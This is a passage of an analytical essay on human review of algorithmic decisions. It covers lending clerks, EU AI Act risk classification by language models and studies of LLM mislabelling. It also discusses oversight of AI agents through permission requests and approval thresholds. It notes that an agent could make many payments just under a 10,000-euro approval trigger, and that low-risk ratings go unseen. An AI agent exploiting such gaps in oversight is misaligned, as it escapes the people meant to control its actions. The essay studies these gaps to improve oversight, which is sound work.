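An explanation's usefulness seems to depend on how easily the reader can check it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people rely less on wrong predictions when checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task themselves. A reviewer can easily compare "Stated income 290 euros" with a payslip, but can't do the same with "Weak overall profile", however well the AI phrases it. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, similarly describe AI-written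 explanations as cues for trust rather than aids to a decision, even though they score well for plausibility and coherence.

If Calder asked clerks to give reasons when they accept a refusal, they could paste in the model's rationale. Each entry would then be specific to the applicant and pass the matching test, even though the clerk had contributed nothing. To prevent this, Calder could hide the rationale until the clerk has written her own note, or require her to cite a document.

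### Who gets the blame

A reviewer also has to think about what will happen to her if she is wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the score is wrong, L_A the blame she expects for accepting a wrong score, and L_O the blame for overriding a right one. If she cares only about blame, she will override when

*q* > L_O / (L_O + L_A).

If a reviewer expects equal blame for wrongly overriding a score and wrongly accepting one, she overrides whenever she thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. If she expects four times as much blame for a mistaken override, she needs to be 80 per cent sure that the score is wrong. Requiring reasons only for overrides may further increase the blame she expects for a mistaken override, because only overrides then leave a signed document. The Home Office's IPIC tool and the supervisor's approval required in Allegheny County place a similar extra burden on people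 who disagree.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear is reasonable. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants held the doctor more liable for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. But when it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's liability. In the first situation, a doctor who rejected the advice also departed from standard care, which may explain part of the extra blame.

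*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to the reviewer's. Mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. Both studies used short written cases and individual opinions, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

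Accepting the score doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will escape blame either. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) warns that managers and other observers may overestimate how much a user contributed to a bad outcome, and hold her responsible even when she was right to trust the system. This is another example of the moral crumple zone. Some reviewers may respond by intervening too much, to show that they acted.

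No-fault compensation could weaken these incentives. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes paying injured patients without first proving that somebody was at fault, so they would have less need to show that the doctor should have overruled the machine. The hospital could still blame the doctor, however, so L_O would fall only if the hospital also changed how it investigates mistakes.

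Rewards for catching errors have a different weakness. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating human overseers becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a proper check takes a clerk two euros' worth of effort and always finds any error. If the model is wrong once in 10 files, a bonus of 20 euros per error makes checking worthwhile. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the bonus has to be 2,000 euros. Seeded cases would make errors common enough for smaller bonuses to work.

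### Which decisions should need a reason?

Calder's clerks override 10 refusals and confirm 990 in a typical month. If an explanation takes three minutes, the arrangements cost very different amounts.

| Rule | Explanations a month | Clerks' time | Extra time an override costs compared with accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 10 | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Every decision | 1,000 | 50 hours | None |
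| Random 5 per cent of all decisions | 50 | 2.5 hours | None |

Requiring reasons only for overrides adds little work overall, but a clerk who spends 40 seconds on a file can avoid more than four times that much work by agreeing with the score. The rule is common in hospitals and public agencies, but that doesn't show whether it makes reviewers check more carefully. Researchers have studied Kentucky's reform closely, but it introduced the recommendation and the duty to give reasons together, so they can't tell from its effects what the duty did alone.

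If reviewers must give reasons for every decision, disagreeing with the score no longer takes extra work. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment comes closest to testing this, since participants had to answer for their performance whether or not they followed the aid. But they didn't have to write a paragraph 1,000 times a month, and the Saudi records suggest that clerks who did would soon give perfunctory reasons.

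A random sample keeps the burden equal and leaves time for real explanations. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest that clerks should know in advance that somebody may ask about any file, but learn which files only after deciding, because otherwise they would prepare only those. The conditions also suggest that the auditor should check each explanation against the documents the clerk opened. But a 5 per cent sample would include an override only about every second month, so Calder would still need short reason codes for the rest.

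No trial appears to have compared these three rules, or to have tested random requests for reasons on people who review risk scores. A lender could run such a trial by randomly assigning clerks to each rule, or to a fourth group that gives no reasons, and planting the same wrong scores in every queue. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 50 per cent, the trial would need nearly 400 planted errors per group, and more if each clerk handles many of them. Some hospitals could get results sooner because their pharmacists already review overrides. They would only have to randomize which doctors must give reasons and when.

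## What happens when the thing being scored is an AI system?

Calder's lending model needs a risk level of its own, because the duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on a system depend on its level. Suppose Calder's departments report 300 uses of AI, from the lending model to an assistant that drafts emails. If each use takes half a day to classify, the company's two compliance officers would need 75 working days to finish the list. A language model can propose a level for every entry in an afternoon.

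The work also needs expertise that few companies have. In *Self-Service or Not?*, the study of a classification tool, practitioners most often said they wanted access to experts, and some questions required familiarity with EU product law.

Calder's officers would review the model's proposals much as its clerks review refusals. But a borrower eventually repays or defaults, whereas no later event will show that a "low risk" label was wrong unless a regulator or court happens to examine the system, which the label makes less likely.

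### How the AI Act assigns a level

Article 6 classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The Act separately bans a few practices.

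An AI system's risk level affects what its provider must do. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the rules and register it in an EU database.

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid the high-risk level if it poses no significant risk of harm. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* summarises the four situations in Article 6(3) where this may apply:

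- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Even if one of these applies, a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances or performance at work.

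A provider who relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and show it to the authorities on request. This resembles an override with reasons, because Annex III sets a default of "high-risk" and the provider departs from it in writing. Unlike Calder's clerks, who gain nothing from overriding a refusal, a provider saves a lot of work by lowering its own system's risk level. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose methods or adjust measurable features to get a lower level.

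They also point out that the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but there are several ways to combine them. Suppose system A does minor harm to 1 person in 10, and system B does harm 100 times as bad to 1 person in 1,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives both the same risk. A method that considers severity first would rank B higher, so B's provider would prefer to multiply. Gasiola and colleagues think the severity-first method fits the Act better.

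### What changed in 2026

The Commission's original proposal for the AI omnibus would have let providers use Article 6(3) without registering the system, though they would still have had to document their assessment (Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*). The final law kept registration and only simplified the information that providers must supply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Registration is a real safeguard because it lets people find out that an assessment exists, which they could not do if the only record were in a company's files.

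The omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties and changed the definition of a safety component. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant solely for convenience or better performance does not, even inside a regulated product.

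The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May, before the omnibus was final. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For Annex III, the draft relies mainly on the purpose the provider states, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a disclaimer or narrow description won't help a provider if people will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

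### A tool that sorts job applications

Calder's recruiters have used a general-purpose AI assistant to build a tool that reads job applications and sorts them into "strong", "possible" and "weak". On the inventory form, a recruiter writes that the tool "organises incoming CVs so that staff can review them". The language model reads the form and proposes "low risk", because the tool does a preparatory task and a person decides whom to interview.

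That is a reasonable conclusion from the form, but the compliance officer asks to see the tool working. She learns that it rates each applicant's likely performance from their job history, and that recruiters opened only 4 of the last 200 "weak" applications. She objects first that the sorting is more than preparation because it influences who gets an interview. That is open to argument, since most preparation influences what comes next. Her second objection is decisive, because the tool evaluates individuals from their personal data, which is profiling, and Article 6(3) can't apply to profiling.

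CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If a recruiter uses it to translate or summarise CVs and then assesses the candidates herself, her company is only a deployer. If her team builds an agent that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. The officer's objection therefore affects Calder's role as well as the tool's risk level, and Calder may face the heavier duties of a provider.

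| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description given to the model | "Organises incoming CVs so that staff can review them" |
| Proposed level and rationale | Low risk: preparatory task, human decides |
| Judgement before seeing the proposal | Recruitment is in Annex III. Need to see the output |
| Final level | High risk |
| Reason code | Relevant fact missing from the description |
| Free text | Rates each applicant from job history. This is profiling, so Article 6(3) does not apply |
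| Evidence relied on | The tool's instructions; three sample ratings; log of opened applications |
| Legal texts used | AI Act as amended in July 2026; draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 |
| Review again | When the final guidelines appear, or if the tool changes |

The last two fields had no equivalent in Ellis's record. A legal level can become wrong if the law, its official interpretation or the system changes. For example, if the recruiters removed the ratings and the three piles, and the tool only deleted duplicates and put CVs into a common format, "low risk" might be correct.

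The record also includes the recruiter's description, since the error began there. A more accurate model would have made the same proposal from the same form. Calder would benefit more from a better form, perhaps one with a question about whether the tool rates, ranks or filters people.

If the officer types her objection into the chat and the model changes its answer to "high risk", the change is weak evidence that she is right. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user told AI systems that their answers might contain hallucinations and asked them to answer again. In this harder test, which also began with a long conversation, GPT-5.5 with web search gave fully correct answers 84.8 per cent of the time, compared with 89.1 per cent in a simple test. A weaker system improved from 70.9 to 76.7 per cent. Even a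 challenge that contains no argument can therefore make an answer better or worse.

### How accurate are the proposed levels?

In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Nokia Bell Labs used GPT-4 to invent 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices and classify them by risk. Two of the researchers classified the same uses by hand and agreed with the model on 85 per cent. In all the other cases, about 21, the model had classified a high-risk use as low-risk. Many of these uses concerned vulnerable groups, government and democracy, or critical infrastructure.

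The 85 per cent figure makes the model look safer than it was. The researchers disputed none of its high-risk labels, so all the errors were among the low-risk ones, and a company that reviewed only the high-risk labels would have found nothing to correct. Between 27 and 37 per cent of the low-risk labels were wrong, depending on whether the published totals include the corrections.

Some of the researchers' own labels may also be wrong. A compliance expert confirmed the model's errors but examined only the cases where the researchers and the model disagreed, so any mistake they shared would have remained. The researchers also relied partly on amendments proposed before the Act was final. For example, they treated monitoring the health of elderly people as high-risk because it may affect a vulnerable group, but the final Annex III has no general category for vulnerable people. The study therefore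 doesn't give an error rate for the law as it now stands.

In *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), the figure was higher, with compliance experts judging 94.5 per cent of GPT-4's risk levels for uses of facial recognition to be correct. But the experts were assessing the model's answers, and accepting an answer may be easier than reaching it independently. AI developers who had not seen the levels considered most of the uses only slightly risky for society, although the model had classed more than half as high-risk or prohibited. The developers were judging social risk and the model was applying a legal test, so both could be right, but a company can't rely on its developers' sense of danger to reveal a wrong legal level.

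A newer benchmark gives separate results for each level. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested a small Mistral model that could look up relevant articles of the Act. In the table, precision is the share of the model's labels at that level that were correct, and recall is the share of scenarios at that level that it found. The F1 score combines them:

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

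| Level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model classified only 29 per cent of the minimal-risk scenarios correctly and gave the rest a higher level. This is the opposite of GPT-4's error and usually less harmful. "Limited risk" covers systems subject to requirements such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out of their list because legal scholars have argued that it isn't a distinct level, so some confusion at this boundary is understandable.

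The result for high-risk systems matters more to Calder. Suppose 60 of its 300 uses are truly high-risk and its model also has a recall of 0.88. The model finds 53 and misses 7. If the officers save time by reviewing only the uses it marks as high-risk or prohibited, they will not see any of the 7 that it placed lower.

Another language model wrote all 339 scenarios in the benchmark. The researchers told it which risk level to illustrate and used that level as the correct answer. They did some checks themselves but acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios. One "high-risk" example describes a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which the researchers admit could be a prohibited practice. Scenarios written to illustrate a level are probably also clearer than a recruiter's one-line description of a tool.

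Virgolin and colleagues tested more recent systems on 110 questions about the Act, all written or reviewed by experts. GPT-5.5 answered 89.4 per cent of the questions fully correctly when given five relevant excerpts from the Act. Two of the five specialist assistants did better than all the general-purpose systems on the overall score, which also counted references, length and speed. However, most of the questions are about what the Act says, and a model that answers them correctly can still misclassify a system from a poor description.

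### When the experts disagree

In that test, systems most often failed a question about whether AI that structures information or removes duplicates for an Annex III use is high-risk. The question's author wanted a clear "no". Systems tended to answer "not necessarily", and the AI judge marked 45 of 48 attempts wrong. But the cautious answer is arguably better, because such a tool would still be high-risk if it profiled people. Virgolin and colleagues accept that requiring a clear "no" may partly reflect the question author's preference.

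An error rate is only as reliable as the answers researchers count as correct. In Constantinides and colleagues' study, nine people with legal jobs also reviewed the model's labels, with three reviewers for each use. All three agreed on the risk level for 48 per cent of uses. If they had picked levels at random, in the proportions the study reports for the 138 uses, all three would have agreed about 27 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about new technologies and uses that raised privacy, security or ethical concerns, the cases where a company would most want a reliable answer.

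These reviewers were not specialists in the AI Act, and they spent only about a minute on each use. Specialists with more time might agree more often. To find out, researchers should have specialists classify the same systems independently, without seeing a model's proposal. If the specialists still disagree about a system, an institution shouldn't count either answer as a model error. It should record the disagreement and perhaps apply the high-risk duties until a regulator clarifies how to classify the system.

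### Incidents and agents' actions

The same problem arises when a model classifies incidents involving AI. Suppose a news report describes a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a drug, and a model labels the severity "minor". A week later, the patient is in intensive care. The label may fit the report but understate the harm, so a reviewer who checks it only against the same report will miss the error. A database that uses such labels should include how many entries a human checked, what evidence they had, and how often two people agreed before they saw the model's label. Otherwise, readers might mistake more detailed reporting for a rise in severe incidents.

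AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, need much faster decisions. Suppose Calder's programming agent sends an engineer 200 permission requests a day, and 1 in 500 would do serious damage if approved. An engineer who approves everything is right 99.8 per cent of the time. A developer's published approval rate would therefore be as poor a measure of scrutiny as an override rate is. Calder needs to know how many of the harmful requests engineers refuse.

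Calder could reduce the number of requests by having a model rate each action and asking the engineer only about the risky ones. A "high" rating is then a proposal, but a "low" rating is a verdict, because nobody sees the actions rated "low" before they happen. This may be acceptable for an action the engineer can easily reverse, such as editing a draft, but it is much less acceptable for deleting the only copy of a database. The reversibility ratings in *Can You Undo It?* could help to tell these actions apart, if somebody first reviewed the ratings one by one.

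### Do reviewers catch wrong levels?

These studies mostly measure how well models classify AI systems. None measures how much the final levels improve or worsen when a reviewer can override the model, which is what Calder needs to know.

The survey in Constantinides and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring how often reviewers miss an obvious error. It included one deliberate error, a social scoring system with facial recognition that was labelled "low risk". But the researchers used this error to screen participants and discarded the answers of anyone who failed to correct it, so the remaining answers can't show how often reviewers miss such errors.

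In the remaining answers, a majority of reviewers disagreed with the model on only 10 of the 138 uses, while the researchers had found about 21 errors. So the majority must have accepted at least 11 labels that the researchers and their compliance expert considered wrong. The reviewers may have deferred to the model, rushed, or read the law differently. No comparison group classified the uses without seeing the model's labels, so the study doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

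Some findings from other fields probably carry over. Allegheny's hotline workers could check a score against the family's records, and Calder's officer found the profiling only because she looked beyond the form. An officer who sees just the description and the proposed level is more like Green and Chen's online participants, who had little to add.

The persuasive effect of written rationales is also likely to matter, because language models usually supply a rationale with the level. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how older models performed on a Polish exam for people who decide public procurement appeals. GPT-4.1 extracted facts such as dates with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but the models' legal reasoning was less than 40 per cent accurate on average. Some of the rulings they drafted still looked professional to non-experts. Current models may reason much better, but that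 would not make their remaining errors easier for non-experts to see.

Results from bail and child protection are a poorer guide to how many errors reviewers will correct. Those reviewers were predicting an event, while Calder's officer is applying a legal definition to facts she can often check, which should make her task easier. But she works for the company that benefits from a low level, whereas a judge has no such stake in a defendant's score.

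Calder could test its officers with 60 descriptions of AI systems whose levels a panel of specialists had agreed on independently. It would attach a wrong level to 20 of them, half too high and half too low, and give a random half of the officers access to the systems' full documentation. Calder has only two officers, so it would have to run the test jointly with other companies. The results would show whether officers catch wrong levels, whether documentation helps, and whether officers are more likely to question a level that creates work for their employer than one that saves work.

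## Should human review count as a safeguard?

If Calder's officers failed that test, the company could not honestly present their review as protection against wrong risk levels. Green thinks many governments are in this position. He surveyed 41 official documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including laws, guidance and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that humans keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, none of these approaches reliably protects people from a bad algorithm.

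He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight that the policies assign to them, so the policies make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt. When such a tool does harm, he says, the blame falls on the staff who used it instead of the officials who chose it and the company that sold it.

### Can people do the job?

Green points out that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. *Human oversight of AI*, a review article in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary tool that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, compared with 80 per cent for doctors.

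Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, a tool is right about 90 of 100 patients, a doctor is right about 80, and their errors are independent. Both will be right about 72 patients and both wrong about 2. Only the tool will be right about 18, and only the doctor about 8. If the doctor overrides the tool whenever they disagree, she will correct 8 errors and introduce 18, so accuracy will fall from 90 to 80 per cent. But if she overrides it in 6 of the 8 cases where she is right and only 3 of the 18 where she is wrong, accuracy will rise to 93 per cent.

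So a reviewer who is worse than the model overall can still improve on it, as long as more than half of her overrides are corrective. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not meet that standard, while the Colorado teams probably did because they had information their tool lacked. Green himself cites Allegheny's hotline as an exception. The first step of his argument holds for reviewers with little information of their own, but it is too strong as a general claim. He also accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he doubts that training can eliminate automation bias.

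### False comfort and misplaced blame

Green's main example of false comfort is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court relied on warnings and judges' discretion to deal with errors in COMPAS scores. He argues that if the court did not trust the scores, it should have kept them from judges until the scores improved. He also finds the ruling contradictory. There is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway, since a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

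That is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning about Loomis's own sentence. But a score can influence a decision without determining it. In Colorado, the score seems to have changed what the teams discussed without determining which children they investigated.

Green also cites the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. This shows an agency using human review to defend a tool, but it doesn't show that the agency would have dropped the tool without that defence.

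Research on public trust supports the mechanism Green describes. According to In-Mind, a growing number of studies find that people are more comfortable with AI in high-risk settings when a human is involved. They expect a human to consider individual circumstances, show empathy and perhaps be open to persuasion. Even a purely symbolic human may reassure them, as a picture of a bank card does when they pay by phone. In-Mind considers the evidence for this effect strong, but finds only limited evidence that human oversight reduces risk. It adds that these attitudes may change as people get used to AI.

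Such reassurance can do good, as when a patient accepts a correct diagnosis only because a doctor has signed it. But a signature could make a bad tool just as acceptable. Researchers could test this by telling some people that the reviewer catches 5 per cent of errors and others that she catches 60 per cent. If both groups trust the system equally, their trust depends little on how well the reviewer protects them. Calder's applicants would learn more from "an employee spends 40 seconds on each refusal" than from "a human reviews every decision".

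For the third step, Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, and the chief's department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility than the detective, who was in something like Elish's moral crumple zone.

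The detective still relied on a match that was clearly wrong, and punishing him did not stop anyone from holding the chief responsible too. The case shows how easily a chief can defend a system with a very high error rate by pointing to the person who was supposed to check it. It is only one case, so it can't show how often oversight policies protect the people in charge.

Green also argues that even perfect oversight would lend legitimacy to tools that are unjust in themselves. Someone who thinks the police should never use facial recognition would still object if detectives caught every false match. Better evidence about how well reviewers perform can't settle the dispute, because the dispute is about what the police should be allowed to do.

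### Proof before use

Green would make an agency justify a tool before using it. The agency would first have to show that the use should not be banned outright. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion, while humans alone should decide when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the two mixed cases, humans would also decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helps them.

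If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must provide evidence that they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The public or an elected body must also approve the agency's report. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

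Requiring agencies to test people and the algorithm together before deployment would reverse the burden of proof. Green found no policy that required such a test. But a laboratory test can wrongly reject or approve a tool. Green and Chen's online participants had almost no information that the model lacked, so a similar test might have rejected a tool that Allegheny's workers could oversee. A test might also approve a tool whose benefits fade once staff stop paying attention to it.

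A laboratory study also cannot measure whether children suffer fewer injuries. The Colorado trial ran for 17 months on real decisions, and its main results were still borderline. An agency could start with a limited, randomised trial with a fixed end date, but it would then be using the tool before it had the proof.

Green prefers human decisions when the evidence is unclear, but keeping a useful tool from staff who make many errors on their own also harms people. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and try other reforms instead of keeping the status quo. That is true, but those reforms would also need evidence.

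He is least convincing about algorithms that need frequent overrides. He says an agency should improve such an algorithm or stop using it, and should add any essential factor it ignores. But the Colorado tool seems to have helped teams even though it left out the current allegation, which they read for themselves.

A city council might approve a report as casually as Calder's clerks approve refusals, but the report would still identify who chose the tool and what they knew about its errors. That would make it harder to blame everything on the clerk.

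### Other jobs for a reviewer

A reviewer who can't correct errors may still be useful in other ways. In-Mind criticises the EU's AI Act for concentrating on risk reduction and overlooking the other roles a human can play. It draws on *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. In-Mind recommends that institutions first decide what the human is for, such as finding errors, making the process more transparent or giving people a way to contest the outcome.

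Each job needs different conditions and a different test. The tests in this table are suggestions.

| Job | What the reviewer needs | How to test whether she does it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong scores | Evidence besides the score | Seeded cases |
| Hear the person | Contact with the person and power to change the outcome | Count how often what people say leads to a change |
| Explain the decision | Access to the factors behind the score | Ask people afterwards what counted against them |
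| Answer for the decision | Control over how she makes it | Check who faces consequences after an error |
| Limit unforeseen failures | Power to stop the model, and the skill to work without it | Simulate a fault that affects many cases |

Calder's clerk does none of these jobs. But suppose an applicant could phone her and explain that her income fell last year because she was on maternity leave. Even if the clerk were no better than the model at predicting repayment, she could tell the applicant what had counted against the application and which document to send, and the applicant could answer. In Kentucky, by contrast, a judge who decides after a phone call from a pretrial officer hasn't heard from Ellis.

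Defenders of human review also value it as protection against unforeseen failures. If a software update made Calder's model read every income as a tenth of its true value, a clerk who sees payslips might notice within an hour, even if she rarely improves on the model in a normal month. Seeded cases based on familiar errors would not show how useful she is in catching such a failure.

The evidence for this defence is mixed. Allegheny's workers probably limited the damage from wrong scores, but they don't seem to have discovered the fault. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment reported the AI's decline. An automatic alarm that went off when refusals suddenly doubled might work better. Calder would still need people who could switch off the model and assess applications themselves, and Green cites research suggesting that automation can erode such skills.

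### Limits on the power to override

If reviewers' overrides do harm, an institution could keep the reviewers but give them less discretion. A bail court might let judges depart from a recommendation to release only if an input is wrong or if they can document a relevant fact that the model lacks. In Ellis's case, the judge could then consider the court register or the charity's letter, but not his accent or last week's murder. Green's scheme allows for something similar, since he thinks too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

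The main objection is that this turns the score into a verdict, which is true for every reason that the court excludes. If the recommendation were to detain Ellis, a judge who agreed that he had a 40 per cent risk but thought jail too harsh for shoplifting could no longer release him on that ground. The choice would pass to whoever set the threshold. A legislature is arguably a better place to decide how much jail a missed hearing justifies, because voters can hold it responsible and the rule is the same for everybody, but it cannot foresee every case.

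The court could let judges give an unlisted reason if a second judge agrees. This would preserve some flexibility but also discourage the minority of judges who outperform the algorithm. In the EU, a company that removed its reviewers' power to reject a score would have to treat the outcome as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The affected person might be better off with an openly automated decision and a real right to contest it than with a reviewer who cannot reject the score.

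No trial in the research described here has randomly assigned limits on reviewers' discretion and measured the results. The bail study estimates what would happen if the algorithm replaced the judges' decisions, which is a more drastic change than limiting their reasons for overriding it.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Financial regulators have also begun to question case-by-case review. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international standard setter, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than reviewing each case.

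The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance on AI in finance that June. It listed the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can undermine oversight, and warned of automation bias. But it also suggested more human oversight as one way to compensate for AI that is hard to explain. A reviewer may be least able to help with such AI, because she can't see what its output is based on. She would need something independent to check the output against, such as a payslip.

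Also in June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, spoke about AI agents that trade and make payments. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing fast, autonomous systems, so her remark doesn't imply that a loan officer can't review an application.

Firms had raised the same problem with the Bank of England in late 2025. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They came from banks and insurers, which save money if they need fewer reviewers, but they may still be right about the speed of agents.

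In its final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB nevertheless asks for more human oversight of AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the intensity of oversight should depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

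This is compatible with the earlier doubts, since a firm can ask for human approval less often and consider each request more carefully. But the value of approval depends on which actions require it. If a bank requires approval only for payments above 10,000 euros, an agent can make a hundred mistaken payments of 9,000 euros without needing approval for any of them.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

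People can review the rules a system applies rather than each decision it makes. The FSB's draft describes a bank whose AI agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and the bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in a year. The draft attributes part of that fall to the agent but doesn't separate out the effect of human approval. Reviewers can test a rule on thousands of past payments, which they can't do with one customer's case, but they may not notice that it treats a particular customer unfairly.

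An independent audit can also find patterns that no single reviewer could see, as the audit of RisCanvi did. It requires good records and access to the system, and the Spanish government has refused access to VioGén. An audit also usually comes too late for the people whose scores it examines.

Appeals let applicants, who know their own circumstances best, point out errors. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed and may lack the knowledge or money to appeal. If 50 of Calder's 990 refusals are wrong and 10 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, even a perfect appeal process would correct only 5 errors. Appeals therefore work better alongside other checks than in place of them, unless the company makes appealing very easy.

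An institution could instead send only uncertain cases to reviewers. In Catalonia, for example, staff could concentrate on the prisoners about whom Singh and Castillo's models disagreed. The Colorado trial gives this idea some support, because nearly all the benefit there came from complicated reports. But models can agree and still be wrong, especially if they use the same faulty records. In Kentucky, Ellis would get a review because his 14 points put him on the threshold. A defendant with 20 points would not, even if 7 of them came from a case that the prosecutor had dropped and his correct total of 13 made him a moderate risk. Reviewing a random sample of the confident cases as well would help reveal such errors.

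The results from Colorado are encouraging for team decisions, but the trial compared teams that had a score with teams that didn't, not teams with individuals. In Douglas County, teams often explained away scores they disagreed with. Teams also take much more staff time. Five people spending 12 minutes on each of Calder's 1,000 recommended refusals would take 1,000 working hours a month, compared with about 11 now. That may be reasonable for a child's safety, but a lender would probably use teams only for its hardest cases.

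The remaining option is not to use the tool. Poland abandoned its profiling of unemployed people, and several American cities have banned police facial recognition. This resolves an objection to a tool's purpose, but if the objection is to its errors, the agency should also find out how many errors its staff make without it. If the Colorado county had asked only how often the teams followed the score, it would have had little reason to keep its tool, but the children's hospital records suggest that dropping it would have been a mistake.
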